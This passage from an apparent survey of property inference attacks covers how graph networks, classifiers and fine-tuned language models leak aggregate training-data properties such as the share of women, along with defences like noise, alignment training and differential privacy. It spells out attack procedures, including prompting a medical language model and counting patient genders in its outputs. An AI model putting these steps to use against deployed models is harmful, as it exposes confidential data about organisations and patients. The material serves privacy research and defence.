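The property had little correlation with what the models were trained to predict: 0.25 for Pokec, −0.01 for Facebook and 0.11 for Pubmed. Wang and Wang point instead to other inputs that correlate with the property. Gender had a correlation of 0.81 with height on Pokec and 0.92 with year of education on Facebook. A model that uses height would carry information about gender even if gender were not an input.

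A simpler explanation may apply to Pokec. The paper lists gender, age, height, weight and region as features and reports that the models had five inputs, so the models apparently received each user's gender directly, and the embeddings could have passed it on. The results of one baseline support this. It predicts every user's gender from that user's embedding or probabilities and then counts the predictions. On the Pokec node property, it was almost as accurate as the full attack against two of the three architectures.

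This also weakens the claim that the attack recovers something the model learned in training. The experiments always compute the embeddings on the training graph, so the embeddings can reveal its users' genders just as the embedding of a new molecule reveals its size. The experiments therefore can't show whether the information comes from the input graph or from what the model learned in training. An attacker with the model's parameters could test this by running every model on one fixed graph, because any difference between the embeddings would then have to come from training.

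Wang and Wang's explanation also relies on some groups having more influence on the model than others. They measure a node's influence by comparing the training gradient with and without that node. In samples of about 700 Facebook users, the average influence on a GCN was 0.038 for men and 0.017 for women. On a GAT, it was 0.057 for men and 0.087 for women. They reason that because of this difference, changing the balance between the groups changes the trained model.

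They also found that an attacker would learn almost nothing about the property from the average loss alone. On a GCN, the loss was 0.65 for men and 0.30 for women. If these figures stayed fixed, a network with 60% men would have an average loss 0.07 higher than one with 40%. The actual difference between networks with and without the property was at most 0.01. The losses of the two groups must therefore shift as their shares change, presumably because the model fits a group better when that group is larger.

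The evidence that the groups' unequal influence causes the leak is weaker. In another set of runs on Facebook, the difference in loss between men and women was about 0.11 for both GCN and GraphSAGE, and the attack's accuracy was 100% on GCN and 98% on GraphSAGE. On GAT, the difference was 0.12 in the opposite direction, but accuracy was only 63%. If unequal treatment of the groups were the main cause of the leak, GAT should have leaked at least as much as the other two models.

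### Adding noise or deleting numbers

Wang and Wang tested two ways for an owner to protect node embeddings before releasing them. The first adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to every number, as Zhang and colleagues did for whole-graph embeddings. On GCNs, a noise scale of 0.5 reduced the attack on first-layer embeddings to about 50%. The second layer needed a scale of up to 5, depending on the property.

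The noise reduced the model's accuracy on its own task by amounts that varied between datasets. On Facebook, noise of scale 5 in the second layer reduced accuracy from 72% to 61%. On Pokec, where guessing gives 50%, noise of scale 1 in the first layer reduced it from 66% to 60%. The losses were largest on Pubmed, at up to 50.7%.

Adding similar noise to the class probabilities also stopped the black-box attack. Releasing only the most likely classes, or only the predicted label, either left the attack too accurate or made the model's output too poor to use.

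It is surprising that noise on individual nodes hides a property of the whole group. Laplace noise of scale b has a standard deviation of √2 × b, so averaging it over n nodes leaves a standard deviation of

√2 × b / √n.

For b = 5 and 9,000 nodes, this is only about 0.07. If the average embeddings of mostly male and mostly female networks differ by clearly more than this, an attacker who averages over all the nodes should still notice the difference. The attack in the paper doesn't take that average, and the paper doesn't describe an attacker who adapts by adding the same noise to the training examples. The defence may therefore work only against the attack in the paper.

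The second defence, truncation, deletes a random selection of the numbers in each embedding. Deleting 10% reduced the attack's success rate on the first layer to about 50%, and deleting 30% did the same for the second. This also suggests that the attack is fragile. If the attacker keeps only the largest of each node's 64 numbers, as in the main experiments, deleting six at random would leave about 90% of the entries in the attacker's list unchanged, yet the classifier could no longer use them. A classifier that responded to a broad shift across the nodes should still have worked after such a small change.

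Truncation also reduced accuracy more than noise did for similar protection. On Facebook, the model was right 58% of the time when truncation stopped the second-layer attack, compared with 61% when noise did. Compressing the embeddings with t-SNE or other standard methods did not stop the attack, because the compressed versions kept too much of the information.

### Leakage from graph networks since 2025

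Recent research has focused on recovering links and whole graphs, which can reveal group properties indirectly. In *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the links of a training graph from class probabilities alone. Their attacker knows the nodes, their features and roughly how many links there are, but not which nodes are linked.

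One version of the attack scores each pair of nodes by how similar their probabilities are, since message passing makes neighbours more alike. Another scores each pair by how strongly one node influences the model's output for the other. If the graph has K links, the attacker keeps the K highest-scoring pairs. Success is the number of links in both the real and the rebuilt graph, divided by the number in either. With ten real links and ten guesses, eight of them correct, this gives 8/12, or 67%. The influence attack reached 100% on this measure.

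An attacker with the rebuilt graph and the users' genders could count the same-gender links. This wouldn't require a classifier for the property, and it would give the actual proportion instead of a yes-or-no answer. The attack wouldn't help with node properties, because it assumes that the attacker already knows the users' features.

Fu and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the model on an artificial graph with none of the original links. It greatly reduced the recovery of links and lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1%. Since it is designed to hide links, there is little reason to expect it to hide the share of men.

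Wang and colleagues, whose attack on graph diffusion models estimates average density from generated graphs, also reconstructed individual training graphs. The attacker matches each generated graph with its closest counterpart among the others and keeps the links they share. This relies on the model repeating graphs it has memorised. In tests, the attack exactly recovered between 3% and 22% of the training graphs. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 36%, which also counts close matches. For a company with a private collection of molecules, leaking individual structures would be worse than leaking any average.

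*Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (2026) trains generators to reproduce a model's sensitive graphs. One of its two attacks uses the model's predictions and the other uses intermediate representations, so releasing internal vectors is a risk here too. The researchers compared the generated graphs with real ones from three molecule and protein datasets, and report that their attacks outperformed existing methods even with half as many queries. An attacker could try to estimate group properties from the generated graphs, but their similarity to real graphs doesn't directly measure how accurate those estimates would be.

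Newer systems combine graph networks with language models that process the text attached to each node. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests such systems with six attacks that infer links, labels or membership. None of the attacks infers group properties, so a system could do well in this audit and still reveal that most of its users are men.

*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies how the links available during training and use affect membership inference. It argues that if an attacker can't tell whether a record was in the training data, recovering hidden properties becomes much harder. That is plausible for properties of individual nodes, but it doesn't hold for properties of groups. In a network of a million users, removing one person barely changes the model, so membership may be almost impossible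 to detect. Changing the share of men from 40% to 60% replaces 200,000 people, which could change the model noticeably.

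## Attacks that use only a model's outputs

Wang and Wang's attack on graph networks did about as well with class probabilities as with node embeddings. Attacks that use only outputs have often matched or beaten meta-classifiers that take a model's weights as input, and they need far fewer shadow models. Access to a model's internals can't hurt an attacker in principle, because anyone who holds a model can also query it, but these results leave it unclear whether that access helps.

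The attacker queries the trained model and sees labels, class probabilities or generated text. Most of these attacks need auxiliary records with the property marked and a set of shadow models, but the simplest need no shadow models. Each attack gives one answer per model about a property of the training set.

### The loss test and the threshold test

The loss test, which Suri and Evans introduced in 2021, requires no training. The attacker makes two test sets, one for each candidate proportion, and picks the proportion whose test set the target does better on, because a model should do best on data like its training data.

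In the invented hospital example, women stay 2 days per point of severity and men stay 3. A model trained on 70% women has a slope of about 2.3, and one trained on 30% women has a slope of about 2.7. Suppose every patient in the test sets has a severity score of 1. With squared error as the loss, a model with slope β has an average loss of

p(β − 2)² + (1 − p)(3 − β)²

on a test set with a share p of women. The first model has a loss of 0.21 on the test set with 70% women and 0.37 on the one with 30%. For the second model, the two numbers swap places, so the loss test gets both models right.

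The test fails if one group is harder to predict. Suppose half of the women stay a day longer than expected and the other half a day less. The slopes don't change, but the loss rises by p.

| Training data | Slope | Loss on test set with 70% women | Loss on test set with 30% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% women | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 30% women | 2.7 | 1.07 | 0.51 |

Both models now do better on the test set with 30% women, so the loss test always outputs "30%" and is right half the time.

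The threshold test uses shadow models to correct for this. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each proportion, picks the test set on which the two groups differ most, and finds the cut-off that best separates them. In the table, the two models differ by 0.16 on either test set, and a cut-off of 0.59 on the second separates them. Both tests also work with accuracy instead of loss, so the attacker only needs the target to return labels.

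Suri and Evans compared these tests with the set-based meta-classifier, which takes a model's weights as input and which they trained on 1,000 shadow models per proportion. No attack was best in every experiment, and the threshold test beat the meta-classifier in about 30% of them. In their stricter retest on census data, the threshold test matched the meta-classifier's 62% accuracy for the share of women. For race, it reached 92.4%, close to the meta-classifier's near-perfect accuracy. The loss test was right only about 50% of the time for both properties.

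Both simple tests failed to infer a graph's average number of links, but the meta-classifier could distinguish averages that differed by only one link. The graph contained citations between computer science papers, and the target model predicted each paper's subject. A version of the meta-classifier that estimated the average directly had a mean squared error of 0.39, or a typical error of about 0.6 links. Always answering 13, the middle of the range from 9 to 17, would give a mean squared error of 6.7. The attack did even better on averages of 12.5 and 13.5, which its training examples did not include.

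A second graph experiment gave the opposite result. The target models detected infected computers from network traffic, and the property was the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other. When the attacker and the trainer drew on the same pool of graphs, the meta-classifier was almost perfect with only ten shadow models. With separate pools, it fell to about 51%, while the loss test reached 63%. The near-perfect score must have come largely from the shared data.

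### How many records a leak is worth

Being right 90% of the time is more impressive when the choice is between 50% and 52% women than when it is between 50% and 100%. To compare attacks, Suri and Evans therefore convert accuracy into a number of randomly drawn records, as in the tests on support vector machines. They prove that with n records, nobody can distinguish the proportions α₀ and α₁ with an accuracy above

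½ + ½√(1 − ρⁿ),

where ρ is the larger of two ratios: the smaller share with the property divided by the larger, and the smaller share without it divided by the larger. Setting this limit equal to an attack's accuracy ω and solving for n gives their measure of leakage:

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log ρ.

For an attack that distinguishes 50% women from 20% with 89.8% accuracy, the ratios are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so ρ is the larger, 0.625. The numerator is log 0.366 = −1.00 and the denominator is log 0.625 = −0.47, so n_leaked is 2.1.

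The formula's result is a minimum, because the limit in the proof is loose. An attacker who drew records and counted the women would need about 15 records to reach 89.8%. The gap is much wider when the two proportions are close. For telling 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy, the formula gives 42 records, but counting would take roughly 6,800. Suri and Evans therefore understate the leakage when they conclude that most attacks reveal less than two random records would. The figure of about 21 records in the later tests on support vector machines also understates it.

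For attacks that estimate the proportion α, the formula is n_leaked = α(1 − α) / ω, where ω is now the squared error. This rearranges the standard formula for the error of a sample average. The hand X-ray models leaked by far the most, with a squared error of 0.001 for the share of female patients, equivalent to about 269 records. The census and face-photo models leaked the equivalent of 5 to 11 records.

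Those smaller values mean little, because an attacker who always answers "half" without looking at the model can score just as high. That attacker averages 7.9 records over true shares from 10% to 90%, even excluding a true share of 50%, where the score is infinite. The squared errors are more useful. Always answering "half" gives an error of 0.10 over shares from 0% to 100%. On the census data, the attack's error was 0.091 for race, so it learned almost nothing about race, and 0.053 for sex. On face photos, its error was 0.030 for sex and 0.047 for age.

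### Reading a partner's data from the joint model

Two hospitals can train a model on their pooled records without exchanging gradients by using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that reveal only the final result. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) showed that one party can still infer a property of the other's records by querying the finished model.

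The attacker trains 100 shadow models, each on the attacker's own records plus a data set in which the attacker has fixed the property, because the target model also learned from both parties' data. The attacker then follows the standard black-box procedure, sending up to 1,000 queries to each model. Logistic regression was enough as the meta-classifier for most targets.

In the main tests, a group made up 33% of the attacker's records and either 33% or 67% of the other party's. For the census and health data, each party contributed 2,000 records, so the attacker had to determine whether the group made up 33% or 50% of the pooled records. The table shows the attack's accuracy in percent when the model's inputs included the sensitive attribute and when they did not.

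| Data | What the model predicts | Property | Attribute included | Attribute left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Education | Income | 98 | 96 |
| Census | Education | Sex | 83 | 81 |
| Health records | Whether a patient stays in hospital | Number of claims | 75 | 71 |
| Health records | Whether a patient stays in hospital | Sex | 61 | 59 |
| Crime statistics | Crime rate | Income | 78 | 60 |
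| Crime statistics | Crime rate | Divorce rate | 61 | 59 |
| Product network | Good or bad reviews | Type of product | 86 | 72 |
| Medical reviews | Good or bad review | Doctor's specialty | – | 74 |

Leaving out the attribute helped clearly in only two cases, presumably because the other inputs usually carry much of the same information.

Zhang and colleagues also added to the census and health data an artificial attribute whose correlations they could control. When it correlated with the answer the model had to predict, the attack on logistic regressions was right at least 99% of the time. When it correlated only with a few of the other inputs, accuracy was between 41% and 65% for logistic regressions and about 52% for neural networks. A property thus seems to leak mainly when it is relevant to the task. The real data fit this only partly, because sex had little correlation with education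 in the census data and the attack was still 83% accurate.

The attack is easier when a single owner trains the model, because the attacker's own records no longer dilute the signal. In this setting, attack accuracy was above 90% for artificial attributes that correlated with the answer, even when the model never received those attributes.

### Comparing output distributions

The attack in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* uses the same class probabilities without a meta-classifier. Suri and colleagues measure how far the outputs of a shadow model N are from those of the target M with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

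D(N ‖ M) = Σ N(x)_c log(N(x)_c / M(x)_c),

where N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to class c for the record x. The sum runs over the classes, and the attacker averages it over many records.

Suppose the target gives a record probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A shadow model trained on 30% women gives 0.5 and 0.5, and one trained on 70% women gives 0.8 and 0.2. Their divergences from the target's output are 0.087 and 0.026, so this pair counts as a vote for 70%. With 50 shadow models per proportion, the attacker has 2,500 such pairs and chooses the proportion with the most votes. The experiments used a random 80% of the pairs.

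Suri and colleagues tested this attack alongside three older ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over comparisons of a 50% share with ten other shares from 0% to 100%. For the citation graph, they compared an average of 13 links with eight other averages.

| Data and task | Property | Threshold test | Meta-classifier on outputs | Divergence attack | Meta-classifier on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
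| Census: income | Women | 61 | 54 | 83 | 81 |
| Census: income | White people | 59 | 55 | 84 | 75 |
| Texas hospitals: procedure | Sex, race or ethnicity | 50–52 | 50–52 | 82–83 | 50–51 |
| Face photos: smile | Women | 55 | 61 | 85 | 68 |
| Face photos: gender | Young people | 53 | 56 | 86 | 81 |
| Face photos: open mouth | Wavy hair | 51 | 52 | 62 | 86 |
| Face photos: open mouth | High cheekbones | 50 | 56 | 77 | 89 |
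| X-rays: age | Female patients | 64 | 78 | 95 | 95 |
| X-rays: sex | Age group | 69 | 79 | 100 | 75 |
| Citation graph: subject | Average links | 50 | 55 | 93 | 72 |

The divergence attack beat the weight-based meta-classifier in nine of the twelve tests (the Texas row combines three tests). The Texas result is the most striking because every older attack had failed on those records, so anyone who had used the older attacks to test the hospitals' models would have concluded that the models were safe.

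The output-based attack can do better even if weights contain no less information than outputs, because the meta-classifier has to learn from a limited number of shadow models which of many thousands of parameters matter, while the divergence attack only compares probabilities. Weights can also reveal a property that outputs don't. Wavy hair had almost no correlation with an open mouth, so the predictions probably depended on it very little, but the weight-based attack still reached 86%. Low correlation can't fully explain this, because high cheekbones did correlate with an open mouth (about 0.42) and the weights again revealed more. An attacker with white-box access should run both kinds of attack.

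The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In these experiments, the weight-based attack was right 72% of the time on the citation graph, although Suri and Evans had earlier reported near-perfect accuracy on the same graph.

### When the attacker knows less about the target

In the census tests with mismatched shadow models, attacks using simple linear ones failed against neural networks. Across all combinations of model types in those tests, Suri and colleagues found that attacks averaged 87% accuracy when the attacker's models had a similar capacity to the target and 73% when they did not.

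Many image models use a feature extractor, a ready-made network that turns each picture into a list of numbers for a smaller classifier. If the attacker and the target's owner use the same extractor, the attacker's shadow models closely resemble the target. In the X-ray tests, the attack's accuracy was 96.7% with a shared extractor and 91.2% when the target's owner trained a whole network from scratch. In tests inferring the share of women in face photos, accuracy fell from 85% to 71% when only the attacker used a ready-made extractor.

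Hiding the model's probabilities gives only limited protection. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can treat it as a probability of 0.99 for that class and 0.01 for the other, since using 1 and 0 would require taking the logarithm of zero. The attack's accuracy fell from 83% to 77% on census data, from 85% to 78% on face photos and from 99.8% to 96.3% on X-rays. The attacker can recover some of the lost accuracy by submitting ten slightly altered copies of each record and averaging the labels.

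Altered inputs can also strengthen an attack that already uses the model's output probabilities. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. The size of the change shows how close the input is to the model's decision boundary, which depends on the training data. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* added this information to an output-based meta-classifier for image models and raised its accuracy from 89% to 96%.

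### Counting patients in generated text

A language model outputs text, which can resemble the model's training data much more directly than a class probability does. Huang and colleagues measured this in 2025 on PropInfer, a benchmark of medical conversations. They fine-tuned models either in chat-completion mode, where the model learns to continue whole conversations, or in question-and-answer mode, where it learns only the doctor's reply.

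Besides the word-frequency attack, which needs shadow models, they tested an attack that needs neither shadow models nor auxiliary data:

1. The attacker gives the model the start of a conversation, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question."
2. The model continues the text 2,000 times for each of three such openings.
3. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels each text as describing a female patient, a male patient or neither clearly.
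4. The attacker drops the unclear texts, computes the share of women for each opening and averages the three shares.

Two simpler attacks were also included for comparison. In one, the attacker asks the model directly what percentage of the patients were female. In the other, the attacker trains a meta-classifier on perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. The table shows the average error in percentage points for models trained on data in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. Always answering 50% gives an average error of 13.3 points.

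| Fine-tuning | Base model | Asking directly | Perplexity | Counting | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completion | Llama-1 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Chat completion | Pythia | – | 7.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Chat completion | Llama-3 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Question and answer | Llama-1 | 15.3 | 20.7 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Question and answer | Pythia | – | 19.8 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Question and answer | Llama-3 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

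Counting was the best attack in chat-completion mode, where the model's task is to write messages like those of real patients. It also needed few samples, as 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error for Llama-3 below 2 points.

In question-and-answer mode, the counting attack was less accurate than always guessing 50%. The models had never learned to write the patient's message, so they relied on what they had learned before fine-tuning. Llama-1 described women in 64% of its texts even without medical fine-tuning. When its fine-tuning data contained 30% women, the attack was off by 36.5 percentage points, which corresponds to an estimate of about 66%.

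The word-frequency attack does better here because its shadow models show how the doctor's replies change with the share of women, but the signal is weaker than in chat-completion mode. In chat-completion mode with Llama-1, the share of women had a correlation of 0.96 with the frequency of "female" and −0.96 with that of "his". In question-and-answer mode, the most strongly correlated of the five selected words was "scanty", at 0.82.

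Some of the words selected for Llama-3 in question-and-answer mode, such as "squats" and "particular", have no obvious connection with sex. They may have been selected by coincidence, since the attacker picks the best words from a large vocabulary using only 35 or 42 shadow models. The best number of words varied from fewer than 5 for Llama-1 to about 70 for Pythia. A real attacker would have to find this number using the shadow models alone.

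Huang and colleagues also tried to infer what share of the conversations were about each of three medical topics. Both the patient and the doctor usually mention the topic, so counting should work in either mode. Mental disorders made up 5.1% of the conversations, and the error was at most 2.6 percentage points. Digestive disorders made up 12.7%, with an error of at most 3.9 points. Childbirth made up 10.6%, with an error between 4.6 and 8.0 points. Before fine-tuning, the models hardly ever wrote about childbirth, perhaps because of earlier safety training, and fine-tuning only partly changed this.

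These results are weaker evidence than those for sex because each topic was tested at only one true share. For mental disorders, counting texts from Pythia before fine-tuning gave an error of 1.84 points, compared with 1.82 and 1.88 after fine-tuning. The attack may therefore have revealed nothing about the fine-tuning data on that topic.

### Estimating the mix of pretraining data

The same approach can reveal the makeup of a language model's pretraining data, which many developers keep secret. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from only a start-of-text token, then used a classifier to sort them by domain. Across models with known training data, the share of web text in the output correlated at 0.92 with its share in the training data. Finer features of style correlated less well. A high correlation helps rank models, but the estimated shares could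 still all be too high or too low.

*LLMSurgeon* (2026) corrects the raw counts for the classifier's known error rates, just as a server in split learning could correct its estimate of a clinic's share of women. The calculation uses a table of error rates because there are several domains instead of two groups. The method assumes that the text a model generates in each domain has the same characteristics as the training text in that domain.

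Another method uses the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, instead of outputs or weights. Developers often build one by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, so the order of the merges reflects how common each pair was. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes this method, which dates from 2024. It compares the merge order with candidate collections of text to estimate the share of each language or type of source in the tokenizer's training data. That data may differ from the model's training data.

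### Alignment training as a defence

Developers routinely use alignment training to change how language models behave, for instance to make them refuse dangerous requests. In 2026, Huang and colleagues used it to make a fine-tuned model write about men and women equally often, whatever its training data contained. The method doesn't require the original data or a new round of fine-tuning.

They adapted two common methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. If the model writes about women too often, the developer prefers texts about men, and the other way round. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the loss is

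−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]),

where π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under the original one, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write a batch of texts and rewards the ones that would bring it closer to the target. If 65% of a batch describes women, each text about a man earns 1 and each text about a woman earns 0. Training stops when the share of texts about women is within 3 percentage points of 50%. GRPO measures this share again for every batch, so it can correct itself during training.

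The table shows the attacks' average errors, in percentage points, on Llama-1 models fine-tuned on data with 30%, 50% or 70% women. A higher error means better protection, up to 13.3 points, which is the average error from always guessing 50%.

| Defence | Chat completion: counting | Chat completion: word frequency | Question and answer: counting | Question and answer: word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
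| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 28.8 |

In chat-completion mode, both methods defeated the counting attack. The word-frequency attack became less accurate but was still much better than always answering "half". Rebalancing the data before fine-tuning protected better against the word-frequency attack, whose error was then 13.4 points, but it requires retraining the model.

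The defence also weakens when the attacker changes the opening text. With four openings that the alignment training had not used, the counting attack's average error was 4.2 points without a defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. One opening asked the model to imagine someone explaining their health concerns during a consultation. With that opening, the error against GRPO was only 4.6 points.

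An error above 13.3 points doesn't necessarily mean the model is safe either, because a predictably wrong estimate still carries information. With the new openings, the correlation between the share of women in the training data and the frequency of "his" changed from −0.93 to +0.54 after DPO. The model had overcorrected, and an attacker who knew this could use the reversed correlation to estimate the share of women. The frequency of "her" still had a correlation of at least 0.90 with that share under both methods. The shadow models described in the experiments copy the target's fine-tuning but not its alignment training. An attacker who copied both could learn which words remain informative.

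How well the defence works also depends on the target share. In a test with two medical topics, Huang and colleagues set the target at 5% for each. The true share of digestive disorders was 12.7%, and the defence raised the counting attack's error from 0.8 points to 4.1 with DPO and 4.9 with GRPO. But the true share of mental disorders was 5.1%, so the defence moved the model's output closer to the true share and cut the attack's error from 2.9 points to 0.6 with DPO and 1.3 with GRPO.

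It is also unclear how much the defence reduces the models' usefulness, because neither data set is a good test of both protection and usefulness. On the medical conversations, the score for answer quality hardly changed, but the base model scored just as well without fine-tuning, so the score doesn't indicate whether the defence preserved the benefit of fine-tuning. A second data set, of medical calculations, is a better test of usefulness, because fine-tuning in chat-completion mode raised accuracy from 17% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% after either defence. However, the undefended models leaked little on that data set, where the counting attack's error was 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 for always giving the same answer.

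## Differential privacy and other defences

Alignment training works only for language models, and adding noise to embeddings helps only owners who release embeddings. A more general defence needs a clear statement of what it should protect, and researchers disagree about that.

### Company secrets and personal privacy

Ateniese and colleagues were concerned with trade secrets and wrote that they were "not interested in privacy leaks". The speech recordings in their example contain ordinary words that nobody needs to keep private, so the victim is the company that collected them. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* similarly counts a property as confidential when it relates to proprietary information or intellectual property that the owner doesn't want to share.

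Domingo-Ferrer focuses instead on the people in the data. Statisticians who publish data try to stop readers from linking a record to a named person or learning a confidential fact about that person, such as an income or a diagnosis. Knowing that a data set consists mainly of white men does not let a reader do either. Domingo-Ferrer also worries about overreaction, because differential privacy can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and strict European rules could push developers into accepting that loss for little benefit.

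Part of the reply comes from Domingo-Ferrer's own discussion of membership inference. If everyone in a training set has a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in it also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Similarly, an attacker who already knows that the neighbour's record is in the data, and then infers that nearly all the patients have HIV, learns that the neighbour very probably has it. The inference is weak when the share of patients with the disease is near one half, so the danger to individuals comes mainly from extreme proportions, which are also the easiest to detect.

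Hartmann and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker wants to know whether a particular person contributed to a database of cancer patients. Ordinary membership inference would require that person's exact records, but in this variant the attacker needs only a rough idea of their weight and blood pressure. The two hypotheses in the game are that the database contains the person's measurements and that it does not.

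Leaking other properties can do harm without exposing any individual. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, mention a hospital's mortality rate and a drug company's findings on how well a new medicine works. *Lessons Learned* gives the example of a model that detects anomalies on a computer network. If the model reveals which types of machine are on the network, that information helps someone plan a malware attack.

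Domingo-Ferrer is probably right that most published attacks threaten organisations more than the people in their data. That is a reason to doubt that privacy law is the right remedy, but organisations still have secrets worth protecting. In any case, the burdensome defence that Domingo-Ferrer objects to wouldn't stop property inference.

### Why differential privacy does not hide a proportion

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of a computation. If D and D′ are data sets that differ in one record, a training procedure M with privacy parameter ε must satisfy

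Pr[M(D) = ω] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = ω]

for every possible result ω. With ε = 1, replacing one patient's record changes the probability of any particular model by a factor of at most 2.7.

The guarantee weakens quickly as more records change. For a change to k records, the factor becomes e^(kε). *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) states this rule for groups of entries. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records and wants to hide whether 40% or 50% of its patients are women. The difference is 1,000 records, so with ε = 1 the factor is e^1,000, a 435-digit number that is too large a limit to rule anything out.

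Differential privacy would even let the hospital publish the number of women. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is one patient if ε = 1. Everyone would know the share of women almost exactly, and the guarantee would still hold, because it only limits what people can learn about any one patient. To reduce the factor for 1,000 records to 2.7, the hospital would need ε = 0.001. The published number would then be off by 1,000 patients on average, or 10 percentage points.

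Zhang and colleagues point out that differential privacy is designed to let analysts learn about a population without exposing individuals. Enough noise to hide a participant's whole data set would also hide its proportions, but the joint model couldn't learn with that much noise in tests by Melis and colleagues.

Even if the guarantee is weak, the noise could still hinder an attack. Ateniese and colleagues tested this in 2013 with k-means, which sorts records into clusters and represents each cluster by its centroid, the average of its records. They built two versions of a traffic classifier, one with the noise that differential privacy requires, and ran both on 70 training sets. When they plotted the centroids for each version, those from training sets with Google traffic lay in clearly different places from those without it.

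Ateniese and colleagues concluded that a system with differential privacy is "utterly insecure" against their attack. Their experiment is too weak to support that, because they compared the plots by eye and reported neither an attack accuracy nor the amount of noise.

They also dismiss adding noise to the data before training, because their attacker wants to know about the data the model was trained on, noise included. This reasoning makes sense for a competitor who wants to copy a good product, but less so for a rival who wants to know about a hospital's real patients.

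Two papers from 2026 provide better evidence. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, trained neural networks on men's records only to predict income, and measured how much their accuracy differed between men and women. An attacker can use this gap to infer which group the training data came from. The gap was 14.3 percentage points without differential privacy and between 13.2 and 13.8 points with it, for values of ε from 1 to 5. *QuanText* reports a similar result for artificial text generated with differential privacy. An attacker could still estimate the proportions in the original data with a small error, which barely changed as ε went from 1 to 4.

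### Definitions that name the secret

A definition called Pufferfish privacy lets the data owner specify the secret. The owner lists pairs of statements that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, such as "30% of the patients are women" and "70% of the patients are women", along with a set of assumptions, θ, about how the data could have arisen. For each pair s₁ and s₂, in either order, the published result must satisfy

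Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ].

Seeing the result can multiply the attacker's odds on either statement in a pair by at most e^ε. If both statements were equally likely beforehand and ε = 0.1, the attacker can become at most 52.5% sure of either one. According to *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), differential privacy is the special case in which each pair consists of two data sets that differ in one record, with no assumptions about the data.

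Zhang and colleagues used Pufferfish to define two versions of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the records themselves. A hospital could hide how common a disease is among its patients, even though everyone may know how common it is in the region. Distributional attribute privacy protects a fact about the population the records come from, such as which customers a company targets, since this could reveal its marketing strategy. The choice between them matters mainly when the data set is small or unusual for its population.

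To satisfy either version, the owner has to add enough noise to mask the whole effect of the secret. In the invented hospital example, the slope is about 2.3 days per point of severity with 70% women and 2.7 with 30%. Ignoring chance variation, the noise has to mask a difference of 0.4, so with ε = 1 the hospital would add Laplace noise of scale 0.4. Under differential privacy, the noise can shrink as the number of patients grows, because each patient affects the slope less. Here the noise can't shrink, because the difference stays at 0.4 however many patients there are.

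Calculating the right amount of noise is hard for anything complicated, because the general method compares the distributions of results under all pairs of secrets, and the number of comparisons can grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues offer faster methods, but these need simplifying assumptions, for example that the published result is an average and that the attributes roughly follow bell curves. The weights of a neural network don't meet these assumptions. In 2026, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* noted that such frameworks still had no practical version for machine-learning models.

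Repeated releases can also expose the secret. Bai and colleagues describe a procedure that leaks nothing about the secret when run once but reveals it completely when run twice. Suppose a hospital wants to hide whether its patients are mostly women or mostly men. The procedure publishes the real data set and a random decoy with the opposite majority, always putting the mostly female one first, so a single release does not reveal which is real. After a second release with a new decoy, the real data set is the one that appears both times. Bai and colleagues proved that the privacy losses from several releases add up only if the procedures also meet conditions like those of differential privacy.

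### Treating the causes of leakage

An owner can try to remove the reason the model depends on the property instead of adding noise. Hartmann and colleagues give a remedy for each of the three causes they identified. They tested the causes on small neural networks with artificial data, using the set-based attack on weights and a meta-classifier on outputs.

| Cause | Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
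| The groups follow different rules | Rely on fewer inputs, ideally only those that cause the outcome | Attacks grew more accurate as the rules moved apart, and as the model fitted the data better |
| The model has the wrong form | Choose a form that suits the data | Estimates of the property were mostly worse for models that fitted better |
| The training set is finite | Collect more records | Estimates of the property got worse as the training set grew from 512 to 2,048 records |

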